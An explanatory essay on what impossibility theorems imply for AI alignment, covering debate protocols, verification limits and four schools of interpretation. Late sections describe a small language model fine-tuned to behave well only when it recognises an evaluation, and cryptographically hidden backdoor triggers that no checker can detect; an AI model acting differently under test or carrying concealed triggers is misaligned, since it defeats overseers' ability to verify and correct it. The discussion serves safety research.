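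A judge who trusts the primality test could still decide this case. Barnes and Christiano had also run debates between people about physics problems, in which dishonest debaters could build arguments that did not look suspicious to the judge but whose flaw was just as hard to find. Sum-check would not have this weakness, because it uses polynomials to catch a lie without anyone having to locate it. Debate loses this advantage because it relies on an opponent instead.

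### Prover–estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change Bob's task so he doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

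In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 0.999. On average, one claim is then false, which fits his view that N is not prime. Alice could pick a range at random and say that 0.999 is too low, but she would gain nothing on average. To win, she would have to know something about where the factor is. Bob's probabilities don't have to be correct, as long as Alice can't tell them from correct ones. In the same way, a pseudorandom function only has to pass efficient tests. The proof shows that Bob can find such probabilities without using much more computation than Alice.

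An honest estimator therefore wins on average against a dishonest prover. An honest prover can also win, but only if at least one argument for the claim is stable, meaning its conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Alice's argument about the 1,000 ranges is unstable, since lowering each probability from 1 to 0.999 can overturn it. Even if N were prime, making the argument correct, the protocol would reject it. She would need a different argument, such as many runs of a randomized primality test, where a small doubt about each run hardly matters.

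When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects a true claim but doesn't accept a false one, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. They consider it a natural requirement when human judgements are imprecise. But the 2023 paper's motivating example was a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A contract is sound only if every clause is, so the obvious argument for it is unstable, and Alice would have to find overlapping checks for each clause. An earlier preprint used conditional probabilities in the definition of stability, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later became coauthors found and corrected the error.

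Even a correct theorem does not show that the judge is reliable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists good human input as a separate assumption. People's answers must reward correct claims reliably enough across the questions they actually receive.

### Experiments with debate

The judge in the 2018 paper's experiment was a classifier, not a human, and it had to recognize a handwritten digit from a few pixels. With six pixels, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when two debaters arguing for different digits chose them. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent.

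Many later experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The debaters could read the whole text, while the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of argument written by people did not help human judges. Julian Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023 with longer debates between people. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who saw neither the text nor a debate.

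These judges lacked information, not reasoning ability. A human supervising a much more capable system may have all the relevant information and still not follow the argument. David Rein's 2024 experiment came closer to that situation by having language models debate code before judges who had never programmed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the experiment's findings as mostly negative.

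### Going back to one system

Debate also assumes that the two systems are equally capable and that one of them has a reason to tell the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt both assumptions and return to a single prover. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan had proved in 2025 that the single-prover approach cannot work efficiently for every computation with an oracle. For example, if the result depends on whether an odd number of 1,000 people say yes, one false answer reverses it, so the judge would have to check all 1,000 answers.

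If the result is a majority vote and 700 of the 1,000 answers are yes, changing 50 of them does not change it. For computations this robust, one protocol has the prover fix all the questions and answers in advance with a short cryptographic fingerprint. The prover then shows that these answers lead to the claimed result, and the judge checks a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the answers are false, a judge who makes 40 checks has at most about a 13 per cent chance of missing this, and repeating the protocol lowers that chance further. This version is secure only if the prover cannot break the cryptography.

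Another of their protocols needs only one oracle query, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial that the judge can query at any point. Algebrizing proofs assume this same extra access. A person therefore can't serve as the oracle, although a database extended to such a polynomial could. Nobody has tested either protocol in practice, and it is unclear how many real tasks are robust enough.

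A complexity barrier shaped the choice of protocol here but did not block the goal. Relative to some oracles, a single prover can't convince an efficient judge of everything in PSPACE, so researchers added an opponent or restricted the tasks. These changes alter the rules of the problem but still serve the original purpose of supervising systems whose work people can't check alone. Adding an opponent has a drawback, though, because a debate can fail when nobody can find the lie.

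## Four views of what the alignment theorems show

The theorems about verification, human values and debate have exact statements, but alignment researchers disagree about what follows from them. Some conclude that nobody will ever be able to guarantee alignment. Others think the theorems measure a difficulty that better methods will not remove. A third, more hopeful view is that they help researchers find better goals by ruling out badly chosen ones. A fourth is that the theorems have little to do with how hard alignment is. These views overlap, and several people hold more than one.

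### Nobody can guarantee alignment

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people cannot fully control an AI system more capable than they are. In *On Controllability of AI*, he distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and pulls over before stopping. Under aligned control, it guesses what the passenger wants, perhaps a toilet, and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it decides for itself what is best for the passenger in the long run, and might drive to the gym. Each kind relies less on the passenger's exact words than the one before, but also gives the passenger less control.

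Even explicit control can fail. Yampolskiy's example is the order "Disobey!", which no system can follow because obeying it would mean disobeying it. In their survey of impossibility theorems, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark Yampolskiy's uncontrollability result as not fully rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions", which presumably means orders like this one.

The wider case rests on the variety of limits. Brcic and Yampolskiy trace most of them to a mismatch in size. Deduction is limited because finite proofs have to cover infinitely many programs, as in Rice's theorem, and induction is limited because finite experience fits many possible futures. Some theorems concern different causes that leave the same evidence, like the chess player's wish to win or to lose. Others concern conflicting aims, like Arrow's conditions, or tasks that need too much time or memory. A designer who avoids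 one kind of limit may still meet another. For example, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to finite networks, but they can still take too long to check.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that success at one stage of the problem does not carry over to the next. Even if developers had an agreed list of human values, those values would change over time, and AI systems could help change them. For example, people who spend years working with AI agents may come to accept agents that act more freely. Großmann calls this performative target shift.

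Judging alignment by its results does not solve this problem. If in 2000 an AI system had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, it would have seemed aligned at the time. If Transformers later caused great harm, the same system would look misaligned, although nothing about it had changed.

Even with a fixed target, developers would need to guarantee that a system meets it. Here Großmann cites the theorems of Alfonseca, Agarwal and Yao on verification and those of Skalse and colleagues on training with proxies. Filtering a system's inputs has limits too. In 2026 Sarah Ball and her coauthors constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their result, like the natural proofs barrier, assumes that certain kinds of cryptography are secure.

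Useful and harmful abilities can also be hard to separate. A model that never attacks software may still be able to identify an undiscovered flaw in a widely used cryptographic library. If it avoids the flawed function when it writes a chat program, its odd workaround could reveal where the flaw is.

Großmann thinks even nearly perfect systems would not be enough. If a system failed once in a million uses, and people used it a hundred million times a day, it would fail about a hundred times a day. Groups of systems can also behave worse than their members. Shen and colleagues tested models trained to follow the principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude. Organizations of several models met business goals better than single models but did worse on ethics.

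Großmann concedes that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. The theorems are worst-case results, so they do not show that any particular system is hard to verify. But a general guarantee has to cover the worst case. Some researchers propose combining a model of the world, a safety specification and a program that checks one against the other to get guarantees. Großmann replies that such guarantees are only as good as the specification and the world model.

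The practical advice is to treat AI safety as ongoing work and to spend money now on making institutions more resilient. By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, wants AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem, which Großmann thinks may never happen.

If this view is right, every future definition of alignment broad enough for open-ended use will have its own impossibility theorem. Better methods will make failures rarer without eliminating them, and every proof of safety will depend on some assumption about the world or about what people want.

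### The difficulty is intrinsic

Nayebi proves his lower bounds for agents that cooperate fully and have unlimited computing power. Theorists often make such unrealistic assumptions to prove that something is feasible, and the result may then fail in practice. Nayebi proves that alignment is hard even under these favourable conditions, so he expects real people and AI systems to find it at least as hard. In his view, some of the alignment failures that people observe follow from information theory and are not accidents of training.

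Better engineering would not remove this kind of difficulty. Elon Musk has suggested linking human brains to AI systems, which might let people convey their values faster, but they would still have to convey the same number of bits. The upper bounds are fairly close to the lower bounds, which shows that the lower bounds do not come from a definition that is impossible to satisfy.

Choosing a smaller goal makes alignment easier. Nayebi considers the number of objectives a more basic obstacle than the number of agents, because people mostly need AI systems to agree with them, not with other AI systems. A coding agent that only has to write working, well-documented programs needs few objectives, and his version of corrigibility needs five. He is optimistic about goals like these, but not about encoding all human values.

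He also thinks no method of supervision can prove in every case that a system will stay safe forever. He proved that nobody can verify corrigibility in arbitrary hacked systems, and the proof relativizes, so the result still holds if the system and its checker share an oracle.

Nayebi explains what his results mean for the problem as a whole with an analogy from Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate and a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, written mainly by Edmund Lau from a talk that Irving gave in October 2025, describes two worlds called Adversaria and Basinland. Irving modelled them on a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo, who described five worlds that might be ours, depending on the answers to open questions in complexity theory. If P = NP, for example, we live in Algorithmica, and if public-key encryption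 can be secure, we live in Cryptomania.

In Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Training produces capable systems that find and exploit every gap between what people specified and what they meant. Defences have to hold in the worst case, and one weak point can be fatal. Even a partial solution is dangerous, because it makes people feel safer than they are.

In Basinland, training might pull a roughly aligned system towards full alignment, as a ball released on the side of a bowl rolls to the bottom. Developers would only need to get close enough to a good region, and they could combine several partial solutions into one that works. Basinland is still not safe, because it also has bad regions.

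Nayebi uses his lower bounds to map the rough edges of this landscape and treats corrigibility as a possible basin. Irving does not know which world we are in and thinks it may depend on how developers train and deploy their systems. He points out that we could be in Basinland without knowing it.

In a 2026 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Irving said he did not expect anyone to be able to specify a superintelligence's goals exactly before it is too late. If alignment requires that much precision, he expects people to fail. He hopes instead for a basin wide enough that they don't need to be so precise.

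If the difficulty is intrinsic, future theorems should extend the lower bounds to more realistic agents rather than overturn them. New training methods should run into the same bounds as the number of objectives or rare situations grows, and most progress should come from choosing smaller goals. Partial solutions should break down in the world of Adversaria as training makes systems more capable, but in Basinland they should keep working and reinforce one another.

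### Negative results narrow the search

Paul Christiano expects most problems, especially cleanly stated ones, to be either fairly easy or impossible. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, he imagines generating algorithmic problems at random. Many would be provably impossible, many of the rest would take a year of effort to solve, and many of those left would take ten or a hundred years.

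He gives factoring as one example of a hard problem, but people have kept finding slightly better methods for it. P versus NP, about as clean as a problem can be, looks like a bigger exception.

Christiano tentatively applies this pattern to alignment. He thinks that if alignment turns out to be very hard, the more likely reason is that all the clean versions of the problem are impossible. Messier versions may be possible but take a lot of work.

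One clean version of the alignment problem is to find a general procedure that turns any AI design into an aligned system with little extra effort. Christiano expects either that such a procedure exists or that somebody will find a specific design that nobody can align, along with an argument for why. Researchers would know what to do next in either case.

He would not be too discouraged by a proof that no perfectly general procedure exists, because a method might still work almost all the time. He would want to know how far short of that ideal people would fall. In 2019 he put the chance that researchers could solve AI safety on paper in advance at one in three or higher, though he warned that his numbers were "very made up".

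A convincing argument that nobody can align systems built with today's methods could also be useful. It would have to cover every possible approach, just as a lower bound has to cover every algorithm, so Christiano thinks that confident claims of this kind are hard to justify. But if someone did find such an argument, he expects that more people would refuse to build these systems. It would be much more persuasive than a vague worry that improvising might fail.

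In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving compared obstacles in alignment with the three barriers to resolving P versus NP. He said that the barriers are famous and celebrated results in complexity theory, and that alignment research should celebrate its own obstacles as much as its successes. An obstacle might be a reason to slow down AI development, show that an uncertain algorithm needs more data or care, or give researchers a test that every new algorithm has to pass.

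Obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find, already serve as such a test. Irving thinks they could defeat any method in which AI systems help supervise other AI systems, including debate. Anyone who proposes such a method now has to explain how it deals with them.

Irving hopes for quick progress partly because people have tried so little. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* puts the total effort at a few thousand person-years, most of it spent on a handful of approaches. That is close to the rough LessWrong estimate for P versus NP, but alignment research is much younger and has fewer settled definitions. A new definition can make a hard problem manageable, and Irving thinks some of the missing ones may not need deep mathematics, in which case people might make progress within six months or a year.

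He also expects AI to speed up theory more easily than experiments, because a computer can check a proof. Resolution, a research organization he co-founded, plans to use AI systems to prove conjectures and look for counterexamples while people work on the definitions.

Brcic and Yampolskiy share part of this outlook, although they think complete guarantees are impossible. They call impossibility theorems guidelines for AI safety research, and recommend starting from the limits of AI and working back to present technology. They argue that researchers would then not always be trying to catch up with the latest systems.

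People who read the theorems this way expect researchers to settle many clean formulations fairly soon, often with a negative answer. They expect each negative answer to suggest a better formulation, as oracle results did in the work on debate. They also expect the methods that eventually work to be designed with the known obstacles in mind.

### The real difficulty lies elsewhere

The worst-case theorems also cover systems that nobody would build, such as the AI that tests Goldbach's conjecture before it acts. Researchers who rely on experiments see little reason to expect trained systems to resemble these cases.

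Irving disagrees with these researchers, but he told 80,000 Hours that he understood their confidence. Machine learning has advanced through experiments for decades, and experiments have also helped somewhat with the safety of current models. He recalled discussing the disagreement at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei thought that if developers trained a model on good behaviour and scaled it up, the good behaviour would generalize.

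Experiments have since given some support to this idea. Irving mentioned a recent OpenAI paper in which training a model on good behaviour also improved its behaviour in other ways. Conversely, in another experiment, a model trained to write insecure code began to praise dictators. The impossibility theorems predicted neither result.

AlphaGo shows how this approach deals with failure. According to Irving, one version seemed superhuman when it played against itself and its earlier versions, but a human player beat it easily. The developers fixed this by adjusting the training, without a theorem about all possible Go programs, and the model then beat the human.

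Irving doubts that this would work for a superintelligent system. If a model is too weak, people soon notice and can train another, but a misaligned model might take over before they can correct it. He imagines that each generation of models has a 20 per cent chance of being too weak, which developers can recover from, and a 20 per cent chance of taking over. If the takeover risk in each generation is independent of the others, the chance of getting through five generations without a takeover is about 33 per cent.

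Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks alignment is extremely hard, and the need to succeed without such second chances is central to his argument. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he writes that his argument does not depend on alignment being impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work.

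Yudkowsky doesn't require provable or perfect alignment either. He would settle for a powerful AI that does not kill everyone, but he thinks present methods are not on course to achieve even that. Most sciences find their simple, reliable ideas by making mistakes over many years. He thinks people won't have those years with AI, because their first serious mistake with a sufficiently powerful system will be fatal.

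Christiano gave a similar account of MIRI's thinking in the AI Impacts interview. He understood part of MIRI's position to be that doing things right is generally much harder than just doing them. This claim is about people working under pressure with limited understanding, so a theorem about ideal agents or arbitrary programs would neither support nor refute it.

Neither Yudkowsky nor the optimists in the laboratories should change their forecasts much because of a new theorem. Yudkowsky already believes that alignment is possible in principle, so he would learn little from a proof of it, and the optimists could dismiss a worst-case impossibility theorem as irrelevant to the models they train. They disagree sharply about methods. The optimists expect today's methods to keep working, with adjustments, on stronger models, while Yudkowsky expects methods that pass every test on weaker systems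 to fail on the first system powerful enough to kill everyone.

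## Where the views part, and how to tell a barrier from a badly posed goal

The four views of the alignment theorems rarely clash over whether a proof is correct. They clash over how much a correct theorem implies for the systems people build, and most of the disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. Does the theorem limit a class of methods, or does it rule out a goal as defined?
2. Does it cover the methods people use?
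3. Is it a worst-case result, and does the designer choose the case?
4. Does it rest on an unproved assumption?
5. Does a modest weakening of the goal make it reachable, and is the weaker goal still enough for safety?

### Methods and goals

We can't answer the first question from a theorem's name. Agarwal calls both theorems about checking alignment "barriers". One is an impossibility theorem because it shows that, if P ≠ NP, no checker can be sound, complete and fast. The other is a barrier theorem because it applies only to checkers that test a system's outputs.

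Researchers can look for another method after a barrier theorem, but they have to change the goal after an impossibility theorem. People who think nobody can guarantee alignment expect every broad version of the goal to fail, while those who think negative results narrow the search expect to find a better version.

A theorem can also be very general and still not apply to the methods people use. Relativization covered nearly every proof in complexity theory for two decades. By contrast, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers only methods that assume nothing about how people make mistakes, and developers who train on human comparisons already assume that people usually pick the better answer. The forum question *Searching for Impossibility Results or No-Go Theorems for provable safety* makes a similar complaint about theorems from computability theory, and asks for impossibility results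 about simple models of alignment that don't just follow from a much more general theorem.

### Who chooses the case

The No Free Lunch theorems, which Brcic and Yampolskiy include in their survey, show how little a very general result can matter. According to these theorems, all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a program has seen ten labelled pictures and must label an eleventh "cat" or "not cat". Of all the possible labellings that fit the first ten pictures, exactly half label the eleventh "cat", so every method is right half the time when averaged over these labellings. But almost all of them are random noise, and machine learning succeeds because real labellings are not random. Researchers who rely on experiments expect worst-case alignment theorems to matter just as little.

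Agarwal's threshold example shows how knowing the specific case in advance helps the designer of a checker. A system outputs 1 when its input is above a threshold θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most some limit. Any n test inputs between 0 and 1 leave a gap of length at least 1/(n + 1). If the limit is in the middle of that gap, a sound checker has to reject every aligned system with θ in the lower half. With nine tests, that half has a length of at least 0.05. But in this argument, the limit is set after the designer has chosen the tests. If the designer already knows that the limit is 0.05, the checker can test just that input. The output is 1 exactly when θ is below 0.05, so one test classifies every system correctly except the one with θ = 0.05.

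Designers often can't choose the case, though. They don't choose what people value or which inputs an attacker tries. They choose a training procedure, but not the network it produces. The worst case is the relevant one if training tends to find systems that exploit every gap in a specification, as in Irving's Adversaria, but it mostly isn't in Basinland. We can't learn which of these worlds we are in from a theorem about all possible systems.

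### Assumptions in the mathematics and in the definitions

An unproved mathematical assumption is at least easy to see. The natural proofs barrier, for example, explicitly assumes that strong pseudorandom functions exist. Such assumptions can turn out to be false, and if the Exponential Time Hypothesis were refuted, many conditional results would lose their support.

Assumptions inside a definition are easier to miss. Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some impossibility theorems are too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit their use. For example, the claim that nobody can explain an advanced AI's decisions depends on treating an explanation as a proof, which is far more than people usually ask for. They also mark several entries in their list as unproved, including Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.

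### Weaker goals

The views differ most about what people can do without. Agarwal shows that a checker can have any two of the three desired properties. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can be very slow. Some approximate tools are sound and fast but certify only part of the input range. A program that always answers "aligned" is complete and fast but not sound.

Only the first two are useful for safety, because the third certifies every dangerous system. Completeness is the natural thing to give up, since rejecting a safe system loses money but doesn't endanger lives. But a program that rejects everything is also sound and fast, so the theorem leaves open the practical question of how many safe systems a checker must reject.

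For Nayebi's lower bound on agreement, the obvious weakening is to use fewer objectives. An early version of the work gives an algorithm that needs on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages for M objectives, N agents and D states. Going from 100 objectives to five divides the first term by 20 and the second by 8,000. This helps only if five objectives are enough to keep people safe, as Nayebi hopes for corrigibility.

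The table applies the five questions to natural proofs and to four alignment results. The theorem in the last row is that, relative to some oracles, a single untrusted system can't convince an efficient judge of everything in PSPACE.

| Theorem | What it limits | Are the methods in use covered? | Whose case? | Unproved assumption | Weaker goal, and is it enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proofs | A class of proofs | Most circuit lower bounds of the 1980s, but not diagonalization | The researcher chooses the function and the property | Strong pseudorandom functions exist | None needed, because another kind of proof would reach the same goal |
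| Rice-type results | The goal of judging every program | All checkers, but few people need to judge every program | Worst case, though the designer can choose the program | None, or P ≠ NP for finite networks | Certify one system. Enough in principle, but nobody can do it for a large network |
| Armstrong and Mindermann | Learning values from behaviour alone | Hardly, since most methods assume something about people | Any person, and the designer does not choose people | None | Add assumptions about mistakes. Enough if they are accurate |
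| Lower bound on agreement | The goal of agreeing cheaply on many objectives | Every way of communicating | Worst-case objectives and beliefs, of which the designer chooses only some objectives | None | Agree on fewer objectives. Perhaps enough for corrigibility |
| Debate | Checking a single system with an oracle | Yes, if human judgement is a black box | Worst-case oracle, though human judgement may be easier | None | Add an opponent. Enough if someone can find the lie |

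The natural proofs barrier differs from the other results because it leaves the original goal unchanged. The results in the second and fourth rows require a narrower goal. The other two limit methods, but the replacement methods need something additional that might fail, such as a correct theory of human error or a capable opponent.

### Program obfuscation

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it still works but its code reveals as little as possible. A company could then hand out a program containing a secret key without revealing the key. The most natural definition requires that people can efficiently learn nothing from the obfuscated code that they couldn't also learn by running the program on inputs of their choice, without seeing the code. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six coauthors, among them Impagliazzo and Rudich, proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

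The proof uses two secret 100-bit strings, a and b. Program C outputs b on input a and 0 on everything else. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b. Anyone who has code for both, however scrambled, can give C to D and get a 1. If C were replaced by a program that always outputs 0, D would output 0. Someone who can only run the two programs has no code for C to give to D, and sees only zeros from C unless they guess a. So the code always reveals something that running the programs does not. Barak and his coauthors then merged C and D into a single program.

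Their paper also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, (x AND y) OR (x AND z) always equals x AND (y OR z). If we add a redundant gate to the second circuit so the sizes match, nobody should be able to tell efficiently which one was obfuscated. The impossibility proof doesn't apply to this goal, because C and the program that always outputs 0 give different outputs on the input a.

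This definition gives up the promise that any particular secret stays hidden, and at first it looked too weak to be useful. In 2007, Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed that an obfuscator meeting it hides as much as any other method could. Suppose some other method turns a program P into an equivalent program Q that hides a secret. Nobody can tell the obfuscated P, suitably padded, from the obfuscated Q. Anyone can produce the obfuscated Q from Q alone, so it can't reveal anything that Q hides, and neither can the obfuscated P.

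In 2013 Sanjam Garg and five coauthors proposed the first indistinguishability obfuscator for all circuits. Other cryptographers soon found many uses for the idea, but every construction relied on new assumptions, and attackers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, finally built one from four assumptions with long histories:

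1. In certain groups with a pairing operation, nobody can efficiently tell gˣʸ from a random element, given gˣ and gʸ.
2. Nobody can efficiently tell linear equations with a small error in each one from random data. This is learning with errors, or LWE.
3. The same is true if most equations are exact and a few have large random errors. This is learning parity with noise, or LPN.
4. Some pseudorandom generator stretches its seed substantially even though each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits.

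Each problem has to resist attacks of up to 2^(k^c) steps for some c > 0, where k measures its size. All four assumptions still seem to hold against ordinary computers, though they have been challenged more. Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that a quantum computer could break the assumption about groups.

LWE drew attention in November 2026, when Anthropic announced a quantum attack on certain lattice problems with extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that Anthropic reported no better attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attacks on unstructured ones. This is only partly reassuring, because the obfuscator uses unstructured LWE but with much smaller errors relative to the modulus than mainstream encryption uses.

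LPN has a weaker theoretical basis than LWE. A random instance of LWE is provably about as hard as the worst cases of a lattice problem, but *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still describes a comparable result for LPN as a central open question. Its approach reaches the error rates that one public-key encryption scheme needs, provided that no efficient test can distinguish certain random combinations from uniform ones.

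Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis would give a faster attack on the generators in the fourth assumption, because their structure is simple enough to encode as short 3-SAT formulas. But the attack would still be too slow to refute the assumption or to remove the natural proofs barrier.

Finding an obfuscator that also resists quantum computers is harder. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) call it the main open question in the area and note that many of the assumptions behind the lattice-based candidates have been broken. Hsieh, Jain and Lin, in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, describe similar weaknesses in more recent proposals. Other cryptographers are trying to use weaker obfuscators. In *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) need only resistance to polynomial-time attacks for several applications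 that used to require a stronger obfuscator.

### Agreement among computers

Suppose five computers hold copies of a bank's records and must agree on whether a payment went through. The network eventually delivers every message but may take any amount of time, so when no message arrives from one computer, the others have no way to distinguish a crash from a delay. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that if even one computer may crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the others all reach the same decision.

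1. Suppose such a protocol exists. If every computer starts with "no", the decision is "no", and if every computer starts with "yes", it is "yes". Change the starting values from "no" to "yes" one computer at a time. If every starting point had a fixed outcome, changing one particular computer's value would switch the outcome. But that computer might crash before sending anything, and then the others would have to decide the same way in both cases. So at some starting point the outcome is still open and depends on timing.
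2. While the outcome is open, the network can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after a few others, and still leave it open. Otherwise there would be a moment when the order of two deliveries settled the outcome. If the messages go to different computers, their order makes no difference. If they go to the same computer, it might crash at that moment, and the others would have to decide without knowing the order.
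3. By repeating step 2, the network delivers every message and no computer crashes, but the computers never decide.

Michael Ben-Or found a way around this theorem in 1983, just after an early version of it appeared. In his protocol, computers that find no clear majority toss coins. If all five toss, there is a one in 16 chance that their coins match, which lets them decide. The chance that 100 such rounds pass without a match is about 0.16 per cent. The computers still never disagree, but the protocol has no fixed deadline and finishes only with probability 1.

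In 1988 Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer instead changed the assumption about the network. In their model, messages may be arbitrarily late at first, but after some unknown time they all arrive within a limit. Leslie Lamport's Paxos protocol, which many large databases use in some form, follows this approach. A leader proposes a decision and needs three of the five computers to accept it. Any two groups of three share at least one computer, so an earlier decision always reaches a later leader. The computers never reach conflicting decisions, but they may make no progress while the network is unreliable.

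### Why two successes are not a success rate

People tell these stories because the workarounds succeeded. Nobody has found a useful weaker version of a perpetual motion machine, and more than 70 years after Arrow's theorem, people still disagree about which of his conditions a voting rule should give up. To estimate how often impossibility theorems lead to something useful, one would need a list compiled before anyone knew what each theorem would lead to. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey isn't such a list, because they chose theorems for their relevance to AI and didn't follow what became of each one.

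Researchers working on obfuscation and consensus also had advantages that alignment researchers may lack. They could define the weaker goal exactly, and they could usually recover from a failure. A stalled database can continue when the network improves, and if someone breaks an obfuscator, cryptographers can propose another. Cryptographers took 12 years to get from the impossibility proof to the first general candidate obfuscator, and about seven more to base one on well-studied assumptions. Alignment researchers may not have that long, or be able to recover from a broken candidate.

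### The form of a true alignment barrier

A barrier theorem for alignment would state that no method using only a certain kind of information can guarantee a certain property for a class of systems that includes the ones people train. The proof would probably resemble Baker, Gill and Solovay's, with two systems in place of two oracles. One system would have the property and the other would lack it, but every such method would give the same result for both.

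Research on obfuscation has produced a barrier theorem as well as an impossibility theorem. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh, 2026) studies a form of encryption that an obfuscator for quantum circuits would make possible. It proves that a restricted class of arguments can't establish the encryption's security from any falsifiable assumption, meaning one that an efficient test could show to be false if it were. The theorem doesn't rule out the encryption or other ways of proving it secure.

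The closest counterpart in alignment is a theorem about testing. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers systems that have some clue whether they are being tested. One system might always behave well, while another does so only when it recognizes a test. If the two behave identically in the tests, no finite set of tests can tell them apart. The theorem covers benchmarks and red-teaming, which are a large part of current practice, and it suggests looking at a system's internal workings instead.

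Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to behave this way. It complied perfectly when the prompt clearly signalled an evaluation, but not when the prompt only implied one. Ordinary supervised training on data chosen for the purpose was enough to produce this behaviour. The experiment shows that such systems can exist, but not that training produces them by accident.

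The two systems also have to behave identically in the tests. If a system mistakes one test in 100 for real use and misbehaves visibly whenever it does, it has a 99.3 per cent chance of misbehaving visibly at least once in 500 tests. More realistic tests therefore weaken the barrier, unless the system is very good at recognizing them or misbehaves only in situations that no test includes.

Access to the internal workings isn't always enough either, because code can be obfuscated. Suppose someone adds an instruction to a harmless program to do harm if G(x) = y, where x is the program's 128-bit input and G is a pseudorandom generator with 256-bit outputs. If y is random, almost certainly no input triggers the instruction, so the new program computes the same thing as the old one, and after obfuscation no efficient test can tell them apart. If y is instead G(s) for some secret input s, the program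 does harm on s, but nobody can efficiently tell this y from a random one. So no efficient checker, even one that reads all the code, can reliably accept the obfuscated harmless program and reject the obfuscated harmful one. In 2022 Goldwasser and three coauthors planted triggers of this general kind in some simple machine-learning models, and the triggers are undetectable under cryptographic assumptions.

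This barrier is strong, but it applies only when somebody plants the trigger on purpose. It matters if a developer doesn't trust whoever supplied a model, but less if the developer trained the model and saved every stage. Nobody seems to have proved a barrier as relevant as relativization. Such a barrier would have to cover networks produced by ordinary training, and methods that combine behavioural tests with inspection of the network's internals and knowledge of how it was trained.

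### What would move each view

Someone who thinks nobody can guarantee alignment should reconsider if researchers prove a broad safety property of a large trained network and the proof's assumptions hold through years of open-ended use. A proof about one narrow component would not be enough, since Großmann already grants that developers can achieve narrow objectives.

Those who consider the difficulty intrinsic could test how many separate objectives people have by collecting a person's judgements and checking how well the first few hundred predict the rest. If the predictions soon became very accurate, even for unusual cases, the effective number of objectives would be small and Nayebi's lower bound would matter much less in practice. If people kept giving answers that their earlier ones could not predict, the bound would start to matter in practice. A new lower bound for systems that learn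 their initial beliefs from human writing would also strengthen the view that the difficulty is intrinsic.

The view that negative results narrow the search would look wrong if most clean versions of the alignment problem stayed open for decades, or if researchers kept proving them impossible without finding better ones. A debate protocol that handles obfuscated arguments and works with human judges would support the view.

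Among those who think the real difficulty lies elsewhere, the optimists should change their minds if a model passed every behavioural test while pursuing an unintended aim that researchers found only by examining its internals. The aim would have to arise from ordinary training, without anyone planting it. They should be especially worried if further training made the model better at hiding it. Yudkowsky would have to reconsider if methods developed on weak systems kept working on several much stronger generations. He could reply each time that the system was not yet powerful enough to kill everyone, so this evidence would persuade him slowly, if at all.
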